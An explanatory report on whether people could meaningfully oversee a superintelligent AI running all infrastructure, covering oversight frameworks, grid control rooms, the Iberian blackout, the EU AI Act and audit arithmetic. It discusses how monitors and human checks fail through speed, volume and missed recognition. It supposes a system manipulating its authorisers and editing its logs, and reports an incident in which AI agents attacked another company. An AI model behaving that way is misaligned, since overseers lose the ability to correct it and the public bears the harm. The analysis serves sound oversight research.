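# Could people meaningfully oversee a superintelligent system that runs all infrastructure?

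## What would it mean to oversee a system that runs all infrastructure?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people supervising an AI system with some authority over what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and most research on it concerns tools of modest scope, such as a program that ranks job applicants or a robot on a factory line. It is much harder to say whether people could still oversee a single AI system that ran a whole planet's infrastructure and reasoned in ways they could not follow.

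Infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that a society depends on: power, water, transport, communications, payments and supply chains. No single system runs all of these today, but the one imagined here would. It would match electricity generation to demand from moment to moment, route trains and ships, divide water among cities, farms and power stations, and decide what factories order and where the goods go. It would make these decisions jointly because the services depend on one another. Pumps need electricity, many power stations need cooling water, and repair crews need roads and working phones. This interdependence is presumably also why anyone would want a single system. It could give farms in one region less water to prevent a blackout in another, a trade-off that separate utilities would struggle even to notice. The people who rely on the system would also formally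 oversee it, through a board or ministry with the legal authority to question its decisions, change them or halt the system.

An AI model, the core of most current AI systems, is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts to fit data. Programmers do not write its rules line by line, so even its makers cannot simply look up why it gave a certain answer. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions along the way, such as placing an order or opening a valve. A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2023) suggests that such systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and with far more information at once. Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns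 against building such systems under present conditions.

Alignment, the degree to which a system's aims match what the people it serves want, is different from oversight. A well-aligned system could run everything well with nobody able to check it, and a badly aligned one might do little harm if overseers caught its mistakes. People would still need a way to find out whether the system was aligned and to notice if that changed. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) assumes alignment, imagining a superintelligent authority that at least attempts to do its job, and still finds serious failures of governance. The authority he imagines has a narrow mandate, human institutions keep everything outside it, and the arrangement needs periodic renewal. Infrastructure is a harder case because once one system runs power, water and payments, local institutions could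 run little without its help.

### Forster, Wiener and Good

The worry is older than electronic computers. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in separate underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. A Central Committee is in charge and a Mending Apparatus does the repairs, but knowledge of the Machine has become so specialised that nobody understands the whole. When things begin to go wrong, people complain to the committee responsible, then get used to the defects and stop complaining. Eventually the Mending Apparatus breaks down too, and when the Machine fails, the people who depend on it die. Forster's overseers lose control through dependence and forgetting, which could happen with quite ordinary technology. The Machine is not a superintelligence, and it isn't obvious that it thinks at all.

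Fifty years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), added the problem of speed. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), he discussed programs that learn to play games better than the people who wrote them, and argued that machines can get beyond their makers. A machine may act so fast that human criticism, though possible in principle, comes too late to matter. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Researchers now discuss roughly this problem as alignment.

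In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described a superintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it would design still better ones. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The overseers would then get their instructions from the system they oversee, and they would need some way to tell good instructions from bad ones.

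### What an overseer needs

Recent work specifies the requirements more exactly, though mostly for smaller systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From that purpose they derive four requirements for a person to avert a risk reliably: some available action would avert it, and the person knows which action that is, can carry it out and wants to.

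Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A mere observer lacks it, and so does anyone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would do. Self-control means that the overseer is free to decide and able to follow through. It can fail simply because the work is uneventful, as when a normal person's mind wanders while watching a fleet of driverless cars. Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, since someone with a conflict of interest can meet the other conditions and still oversee the system badly. Sterz and colleagues treat these conditions as matters of degree and consider an overseer effective if they are effective enough for the context.

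Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line for fun. This distinction transfers badly to infrastructure, because if one system runs everything, halting it might stop the water pumps and cut power to hospitals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation in this position, which keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Although the off switch works, hardly any responsible person would use it, so it seems wrong to count it as an ordinary power to stop the system.

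*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control aims to prevent failures and happens before or during operation. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy, where people detect failures, repair them and create incentives to prevent more. This report's question uses "oversee" in the ordinary sense, which covers both. Checking afterwards works tolerably well for fraudulent payments, which a bank can often reverse, but much less well for a region that has lost its heating in a cold week. Any oversight meant to prevent harm therefore has to include control, which needs either predefined limits or human judgement that is quick enough.

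Manheim and Homewood argue that both depend on the ability to detect failures. Further review helps when reviewers miss a failure because they are fallible, but not when they lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure. This matters a great deal for a superintelligence, since adding reviewers with the same blind spot would not improve oversight. Manheim and Homewood conclude that meaningful supervision is not always possible, and that whoever deploys a system has to argue that it is possible for that system.

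Philosophers came to the subject through autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted an account of control from the free will debate to work out when people remain responsible for what such a weapon does. Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Their second, tracing, is that its actions lead back to at least one of its designers or users who has a proper moral understanding of those actions. Tracking doesn't require anyone to operate the system directly, which makes the account attractive for systems that are too fast for people to steer.

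But a system can track some reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which are close to the action (brake now, send this draft), from distal ones, which are further from it, and notes that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. An infrastructure system might meet every monthly target for reservoir levels yet make farming in a valley impossible within a decade. Tracing seems even more doubtful, because it requires a person who understands what the system can do.

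*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025), which is about superintelligence, defines meaningful human control by five properties: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. Aguirre thinks such control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, partly because the people in charge would be like a chief executive living at a fiftieth of the company's speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, finds this comparison "quite persuasive" in his newsletter *Import AI 435* (2025). But the definition leaves out the overseers, since a system could have all five properties while a frightened or bribed board used none of them. Aguirre does discuss competitive races and the economic pressure to delegate, but he treats them as obstacles to control and not as part of what control is.

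### A four-part test

These accounts overlap enough to yield a single test. Oversight is meaningful when people know what the system is doing, can judge it, can change or stop it, and are free and willing to do so.

| Account | Know | Judge | Change or stop | Free and willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Epistemic access | Epistemic access, including which outcome is most desirable | Causal power | Self-control and fitting intentions |
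| Manheim and Homewood | Understanding of the system | Ability to detect failures | Control before or during operation, remedy afterwards | Attention and incentives, as enabling conditions |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing | Tracing, through moral understanding | Tracking: the system responds to human reasons | Tracing, through a person fit to bear responsibility |
| Aguirre, *Control Inversion* | Comprehensibility | Not listed separately | Goal modification, boundaries, override, shutdown | Not listed |

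Sterz and colleagues group knowing what a system did with judging whether it was sensible. This does little harm in the case of a hiring tool, because a manager who can see what the tool did can usually also judge it. But with a superintelligence, people might have a complete and accurate record of every valve and switch and still have no idea whether the overall pattern was wise.

The test should not be so strict that nothing could pass it. Ministers don't approve each movement of a railway signal today, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is right that control need not mean manual approval of every action, because limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide much of it if they preserve people's ability to constrain what matters when conditions change. So the four parts can apply to limits and policies as well as to single decisions. Somebody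 still has to know what the limits are, judge whether they are good and be able to change them.

A water order can illustrate the difference between oversight in form and oversight in substance. Suppose that during a drought the system drafts an order to cut farm water in one river basin by 30 per cent for six weeks and send that water to a city and a power station's cooling circuits. A board of five people has the legal right to refuse. They receive a summary, a forecast and some alternatives, discuss the order for twenty minutes and approve it. This is oversight in form, since named people made the decision within their powers and left a signed record.

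The board knows the volumes, but the system supplied every reading behind the summary, and nobody has an independent gauge in the river. The members can't judge whether a cut of 15 per cent would have been enough, because the only forecast that covers both the river and the grid is the one attached to the order. If they refuse the order, the same system drafts another, and by then the power station has run short of cooling water. One member works for the city that gains. Another knows that only a refusal requires a written report. Sterz and colleagues warn that this sort of arrangement may put people off overriding a system even when they should.

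When a human's job is to approve a decision that a computer has in effect already made, Manheim and Homewood call that human "a veneer" on an automated process. The veneer can also do harm by making the board look responsible. On Sterz and colleagues' view, an overseer is morally responsible because of causal power, knowledge and self-control, and this board is short of at least two of these. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a result that fits this view. After a drone crash, participants who had been given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. People do seem to notice when their part in a decision is nominal, although the experiment measured feelings rather than performance, and a drone is a small thing to oversee.

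The same order could pass the test, but the board would need its own river gauges, a hydrologist with a crude independent model, enough water in reserve to wait three days, a rationing plan that local crews have rehearsed, and members with no stake in the outcome. The board might still vote the same way. However, a crude model would catch only badly wrong orders, and a superintelligence's errors might be subtle. Whether anyone could judge a subtle error depends on why the reasoning is hard to see.

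### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Rost distinguishes two reasons people might not understand a system's reasoning. It may be opaque, meaning hidden from people who could follow it if they were shown it, or incomprehensible, meaning people could not follow it even with full access.

His example of opacity alone is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, with mandatory warnings about its limitations. Its workings stayed secret because the developer claimed them as a trade secret. Yet COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and a competent statistician with access to it could presumably have explained it in an afternoon. Opacity can persist even when people know how to remedy it, whether through disclosure or through better tools for reading what goes on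 inside a model.

Neither would make incomprehensible reasoning understandable. Rost contrasts such reasoning with a judge's 200-page opinion. Few citizens will read the opinion, but a diligent one could, because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. If the water order rested on mental operations that no human can perform, publishing them in full would not help the board understand them. The board could still know what the order does, but it could not judge the reasons for it.

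Rost regards this as the expected case rather than the worst one. He argues that the system would be worth having because it thinks in ways people cannot, and that restricting it to reasoning they can follow would lose that advantage. He is arguing from the definition of such a system, and nobody has observed one. Most of the advantage might instead come from speed and memory, in which case a patient reader could follow every step. That may help less than hoped, because a board that has to decide by tonight can't follow a justification of ten million steps, even if each one is easy.

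A better reason for hope is that people can sometimes judge an answer without following the reasoning behind it. For example, someone who could never have found the factors of a very large number can check them by multiplying them together. Some infrastructure decisions are a little like this, since anybody can tell whether the taps run. But the water order mostly can't be checked this way, because its merit depends on what would have happened to the valley under a different order, which nobody can observe.

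People can unplug a machine without understanding its reasoning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines human control as the ability to keep or regain control of a situation, especially when people can no longer comprehend or instruct the system in the normal way. But without understanding the system, the board would have no reason to shut it down over this order rather than any of the hundred before it.

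## How much infrastructure do machines run today, and who watches them?

Machines already make most of the moment-to-moment decisions that keep electricity, water and trains running. Nearly all of these machines follow fixed rules that engineers wrote and can look up. Control room staff plan ahead, watch, and step in when something unusual happens. AI models, whose rules nobody wrote, are newer and play a much smaller part, and so far they mostly give advice.

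### Inside a control room

A power grid shows the division of labour most clearly because there is little time to respond when something goes wrong. Generation has to match demand at every moment. If it falls short, the frequency of the alternating current (50 cycles a second in Europe, 60 in North America) drops, and a large enough drop can damage equipment. Sensors on lines, transformers and power stations send readings every few seconds to a central computer, which displays them to operators in a control room and sends commands back to the switches. Water companies and railways have similar control rooms that show reservoir levels or signals.

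Engineers call the computers that control physical equipment operational technology. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with eight partner agencies, arranges it in layers. Sensors and valves are at the bottom, then come local controllers and supervisory systems, and the company's business network is at the top. The lower layers generally act faster. On a power grid the division looks roughly like this:

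| Time available | What acts | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of a second | Relays detect a short circuit and open circuit breakers | The thresholds, in advance |
| Seconds | Controllers raise or lower generators' output to hold the frequency | How much reserve to keep ready |
| Minutes | Software recalculates how much each power station should produce | Whether to override the result |
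| Hours to years | Operators and planners schedule repairs, prepare for storms and order new lines | Nearly everything, usually with software to help |

Machines have long made the decisions that are too fast for people. A short circuit can wreck a transformer before anyone has read the alarm, so a relay disconnects it automatically. If the grid's frequency falls too far, other relays cut power to whole districts in an order that planners set beforehand. Many railways automatically brake trains that pass a red signal, and Paris has run a metro line without drivers since 1998. People still choose the rules in all these cases. An engineer can explain why a relay trips at a given current and can change the setting afterward, so the oversight is meaningful even though nobody can intervene during the event.

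Human operators still make the decisions that can wait a few minutes, and some of these have very large consequences. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives the example of Texas on 15 February 2021, when record cold pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts of an extreme winter peak. As power stations failed and the grid's frequency fell, operators had minutes to order blackouts for part of the state. They did, and the rest of the grid kept running.

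Operators don't have minutes to deal with some newer problems. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued its most serious kind of alert about data centres and similar customers, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC had seen large customers cut their demand, and oscillations build up, within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

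### Where AI advises and where it acts

In *Load-Bearing*, a study of US infrastructure for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming "essential" to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. They argue that adoption is outpacing the ability to manage its risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. AI itself depends on power, water and telecommunications.

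"Essential" may be fair for some planning and maintenance, but it would be too strong if it suggested that AI models generally operate the switches. In September 2026, New York's regulator ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) listed the growing uses as inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) adds forecasting demand and choosing which equipment to maintain first.

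However, nobody outside the companies seems to have a full count. In WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Connecticut's attorney general says his office knows the state's utilities use AI but that the extent is not public. The companies may not know much more about what their systems do. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. That is one person's estimate, but if it is right, many utilities can't meet the first part of the test for meaningful oversight, even for modest AI tools.

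NextEra Energy, which owns Florida's largest electric utility, uses AI for more than forecasting. PYMNTS's *NextEra’s AI Saves Florida Customers $20 Million* describes a platform that analyses half a trillion data points a day and coordinates six functions across the utility's power stations. It helps determine which plants run, how much fuel they burn and when they shut for repairs. The $20 million figure is NextEra's own. The platform appears to be in routine use for consequential decisions, although scheduling normally happens far enough ahead for people to review the plan. Reviewers can check whether the plan leaves enough spare capacity, even though they can't retrace the analysis of so much data.

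In control rooms, AI is mostly being tested as an assistant. Kroposki notes that even regular weather can set off many alarms, and an operator has to find the few that matter. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, offers a free test version of a tool that ranks alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi presents a similar tool from a US national laboratory and describes AI's role partly as assisting the operator. Such tools can affect how the grid is run without controlling any equipment, because an operator who relies on the ranking may never look at an alarm that it puts last.

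There is less evidence on AI that controls equipment, and it is less consistent. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) reports that early adopters are moving AI into the control loop, where its output directly changes what equipment does, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee doesn't say how many adopters there are, and he runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for these systems. In Finland, the IT services firm Advania knows of no industrial network where AI makes changes without human approval, according to ETN's *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa* ("AI may not yet decide in industrial networks"). These are the data networks that link factory equipment, so this is little evidence about power lines. Deloitte's *State of AI in energy, resources and industrials industry*, a survey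 of more than 590 business and IT leaders in those sectors, places autonomous operations among longer-term investments, behind forecasting and maintenance.

Timo Lindfors of Advania told ETN he expects this to change gradually, with companies first giving AI tasks whose possible damage people can contain, then loosening the limits as things go well. This is sensible engineering for each company, but it also means that a great deal of authority could pass to AI without anybody deciding that it should.

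### Google's cooling system

Google's data centres are an unusually well-documented case of AI that controls equipment directly. Servers produce a lot of heat, which fans, pumps and chillers have to remove. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 per cent. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the developers let the system control the cooling directly because operators complained that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

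Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks, a common kind of AI model, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discarded actions whose effects were too uncertain. From the rest, it chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that met safety limits set by the operators. It then sent instructions to the data centre, where a separate local control system checked them against its own limits before carrying them out.

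If the AI violated a limit anyway, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time, and the older on-site rules would take over.

This seems to meet all four parts of the test for meaningful oversight. Operators knew the settings, could judge the results with a thermometer and an electricity meter, could really take back control, and had no obvious reason to avoid doing so. They didn't need to follow the networks' reasoning, which sometimes surprised them. One operator was amazed that the system had learned to save energy by using winter conditions to produce colder water.

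Gamble and Gao, describing their own project at DeepMind, report that the improvement grew from 12 per cent to around 30 per cent in nine months. They kept the system within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. They planned to widen that range as the technology matured, much as Lindfors expects Finnish companies to do.

Less is public about what happened next. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that DeepMind's networks ran across Google's global fleet from 2016 and saved 40 per cent, but it seems to conflate the early recommendation system with the later autonomous one. In 2018 the autonomous version was in several data centres. DeepMind later tested similar control at two commercial sites outside Google, saving about 9 and 13 per cent in live trials. Gao co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for industrial plants.

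The design carries over better to other equipment than to a hypothetical system that runs all infrastructure. A cooling plant can usually wait five minutes, its mistakes show up as heat, and operators can still fall back on the old rules. But mistakes in a water order might not show for years.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is useful evidence about how much time operators have to respond, although nobody has blamed AI for it. During a fairly ordinary morning, solar and wind output rose, prices fell, and Spain's exports reached 5 gigawatts. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the voltage became more variable from about 09:00 but did not swing significantly until after 10:30. Shortly after noon the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and switching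 lines, which also raised the voltage.

The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The first large loss came at 12:32:57, when a transformer near Granada tripped, and the collapse was complete 27 seconds later, at 12:33:24. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, and each loss pushed the voltage higher, which disconnected more. Automatic protection cut off customers to save the system but could not stop the collapse. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

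For a few hours, something was slightly wrong. The operators then had half an hour in which they could act, and did, followed by perhaps half a minute in which no human decision could have helped much. People would have needed to identify better limits and protection settings and put them in place beforehand, since a faster overseer would not have solved the problem.

It took nearly eleven months to establish what caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2025), from the association of European grid operators, announced a factual report by 45 experts in October, more than five months after the event. That report gave a second-by-second account of what happened, but *Report reveals timeline of Iberia blackout catastrophe* (Jones, 2025) pointed out that the reasons were still unknown. The final report, from a panel that had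 grown to 49, came out on 20 March 2026. It attributed the blackout to a combination of many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid reductions in output (ENTSO-E, 2026).

These experts were studying equipment that people had designed and whose physics they understood. The inquiry would presumably have been harder if a controller had also made decisions for reasons nobody could follow. A single system might keep far better records than dozens of companies do, so establishing what happened might take only days. But explaining why it happened, the second half of the inquiry, could take much longer or even be impossible with a superintelligence in control.

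### What the law asks

The list of high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act includes those meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

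- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This covers knowing, judging and stopping fairly well. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which partly ensures that they are free to act.

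However, the term "safety component" could leave a large gap. The Act's preamble describes safety components as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as water pressure monitors. On that reading, an AI system that allocates a region's water might fall outside the list because the water supply depends on it. But the Act's formal definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers health or safety, so a court could well decide that the list covers such a system.

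Using a stop button is also difficult at scale because a whole country's infrastructure, unlike a pump or a cooling plant, might not have a safe state.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and machinery, they now take effect on 2 August 2028.

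The guidance from CISA and its partners is already available and covers industrial control in much more detail, but it is voluntary. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They say large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Data should preferably flow out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI standing access to the network. They also advise operators to log the AI's decisions under a distinct identity, check its output against other sensors, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. The agencies consider it an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI decisions are good enough for this work.

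Most of this guidance would have suited Google's cooling plant, which met several of its conditions years earlier. But a human in the loop is useful only when there is time for a person to decide, and there was not enough in the last half-minute before the Iberian blackout. For decisions that fast, the guidance relies on limits set in advance, as grid engineers always have. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that differences in resources between infrastructure providers strongly affect how well they can manage AI's risks. A small water company, for example, may have nobody to do the testing that the agencies recommend.

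### Many systems, many owners

Today's AI systems in infrastructure do narrow tasks and have separate owners. A bad demand forecast in Connecticut doesn't change the water supply in Finland, and engineers who understand the task can usually tell when a tool is doing it badly. The separation also makes investigation possible. The Iberian blackout panel gathered data from generators, large customers and grid operators, and was chaired by experts from two unaffected grid operators. If one system ran all infrastructure, no unaffected operator could chair the investigation, and much of the evidence would come from the system being investigated.

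This separation is weaker than the number of companies suggests. Many sectors depend on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) points out that only a handful of providers build these models, so a flaw in one could spread to systems with different owners. Pendleton and colleagues see a similar concentration in cloud computing, where several large outages have already shown the danger. Governance doesn't seem to make up for this weakness. Clinton, who heads an industry security association, reports that separate reviews of five sectors with no common regulator all found that adoption was moving faster than governance.

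Still, many operators using the same model is different from one system managing them all. A shared flaw could cause the same mistake in a thousand places, but nobody would have to judge a joint plan for power, water and transport. Utilities, farmers and railways now settle their conflicts through contracts, regulators and sometimes lawsuits. This is slow and often wasteful, but each side has people who know their own system and have a reason to object.

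## Can people monitor a system that outpaces them?

If one system ran power, water and payments together, its monitors would have to do the job that utilities, railways and farmers now do by watching one another. They could fail because the system acts before they can respond (speed), because it does far more than they have time to check (volume), or because they don't recognise a harmful action as harmful, even with plenty of time to examine it (recognition). Hiring more monitors would help with volume but hardly at all with speed.

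### The slow chief executive

Aguirre compares overseers to a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of her company's pace. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A one-hour meeting with her takes up more than a working week. She can lose control even if all her staff are loyal. In Clark's summary, they find well-meaning ways to bypass her, because otherwise all their work would wait for someone who is slow and often absent. At the same ratio, the board's twenty-minute discussion of the drought order was a wait of nearly 17 hours for the system.

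*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies a similar idea to a whole society. It describes a hypothetical society that goes through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act quickly, and many of their institutions would still meet on fixed schedules.

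*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) points out, however, that speeding up an agent's surroundings has the same effect as slowing down the agent, and doesn't necessarily make the agent less intelligent. The chief executive can judge as well as ever, but she makes fewer judgements. In Aguirre's story the whole company also runs fast, presumably including its lorries and warehouses, whereas much of infrastructure would not speed up at all. However quickly the planner thinks, a reservoir still takes weeks to refill and the six-week cut in farm water still lasts six weeks.

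The analogy holds best for purely digital actions. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites financial transfers made at machine speed and changes to cloud computing that need only the right credentials. Payments and communications consist mostly of such digital actions. Parts of the power grid can change nearly as fast, as they did in the last half-minute before the Iberian blackout.

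For other actions, the paper recommends physical keys and rules that require authorisation from several people. It argues that such delays constrain a superintelligent agent disproportionately, because the agent wastes so little time elsewhere. If a job takes 100 hours of planning and ten hours of waiting for signatures, making the planning fifty times faster cuts the total from 110 hours to 12 and raises the share spent waiting for people from 9 to 83 per cent. More intelligence can't bring the total below ten hours. The delay is good for safety, but it gives everyone who wants quicker results a reason to abolish the signatures. The paper contends that a system that manipulated people into granting it control would still have to pass these checkpoints. That seems optimistic, because the system could also manipulate the people whose authorisation it needs.

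Standing rules weaken the analogy more. A real chief executive sets budgets and forbids certain things rather than approving each order. A rule that no region may lose more than a tenth of its water in a month without a vote works at any speed, if something enforces it at the moment of action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal version in which software checks each act of an AI agent against machine-readable legal terms and ties the agent to a responsible person or company. The paper lists empirical validation among the open questions. Rules also cover only what their writers foresaw, and the slow chief executive still relies on her staff's own reports to learn whether they obeyed.

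People can also make the system wait. A three-day delay to the drought order is acceptable if there is enough water in reserve, but a three-second delay in balancing a grid might not be. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Few people who discuss superintelligence present not building so plainly as an ordinary engineering option.

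People can react to a problem only after someone notices it, and noticing may take much longer than reacting. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### One harmful action in a million

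Suppose the system takes a billion actions a day and one in a million is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful actions a day. These numbers are invented, but a billion is plausible for all the valves, switches and payments on a planet. Auditors examine 100,000 of the day's actions, chosen at random. Each has a 99.9999 per cent chance of being harmless, so the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 90.5 per cent. The auditors therefore have only about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing even one harmful action.

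At ten minutes each, these audits would take about ten people a year. The auditors would need to examine about three million actions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one, assuming they recognise every harmful action they examine.

An automatic alarm can check every action, but its false alarms could overwhelm the people reviewing them. Suppose an alarm catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On the same day it would flag 990 harmful actions and nearly ten million harmless ones, so about one alarm in 10,000 would be right. Spending thirty seconds on each would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and somebody who has dismissed 9,000 false alarms is unlikely to give the next one a full thirty seconds. For half its alarms to be right, the system would have to flag only about one harmless action in a million, a rate ten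 thousand times lower. Reviewing only the actions that two different alarms both flag would raise the share that are right to about one in 100, but only if the two make their mistakes independently, and an unusual storm might well set off both.

Auditors can do much better by choosing what to look at. Suppose they can identify the 1 per cent of actions that are hard to reverse or that affect many people. The gain depends on how much of the harm is in that group:

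| Where auditors draw their 100,000 actions | Harmful actions there | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% |
| The high-stakes 1%, if it contains a tenth of the harmful actions | 1 in 100,000 | 63% |
| The high-stakes 1%, if it contains nine-tenths of them | 9 in 100,000 | 99.99% |

Even fairly crude targeting therefore helps a great deal. But someone has to decide which actions are high-stakes, and if the system decides, the auditors depend on its honesty and judgement. Some harm also comes from actions that look routine. Ten thousand ordinary valve settings can together overdraw a river, though no auditor would class any of them as high-stakes.

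The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI agents into four risk tiers by the likely consequences of failure, with critical infrastructure in the top tier because the harm may be irreversible. That is sensible for deciding how carefully to treat a new product, but it would not help these auditors much, since everything the system did would be in the top tier. They would need to distinguish actions that can be undone in a minute, such as closing a valve, from those that can't, such as draining a reservoir.

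Once an auditor has found one harmful action, a complete log lets people search for similar ones, work out who was affected and perhaps undo the damage. But it's hard to find anything useful in a log that gains a billion entries a day. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can pick out consequential choices that an agent made without telling its user, such as an assumption it made because its instructions were incomplete, and point to evidence that the user can check. For the drought order, one line recording the forecast's assumption that farmers have wells would be more useful than a record of every valve setting in the valley. The log would also have to be stored where the system can't edit it.

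Limits on irreversible actions can help even when detection fails. If people can undo an action for a week, an audit on the fifth day is still useful. Actions that can't be undone could wait for human approval, but there may be too many to review. If 1 per cent of a billion daily actions were irreversible, people would have to review ten million a day, while a thousand reviewers taking ten minutes over each could approve only 48,000. Approval would only work if rules first forbade nearly all the irreversible actions or if engineers redesigned the equipment to make them reversible. Larger reservoirs and spare generators would therefore be a form of oversight, but an expensive one.

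### Why attentive people miss failures

Bainbridge wrote about factories and aircraft, but much of her paper could apply to AI. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But operators lose the skills to take over when they don't use them. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing, which manual operators used to get by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

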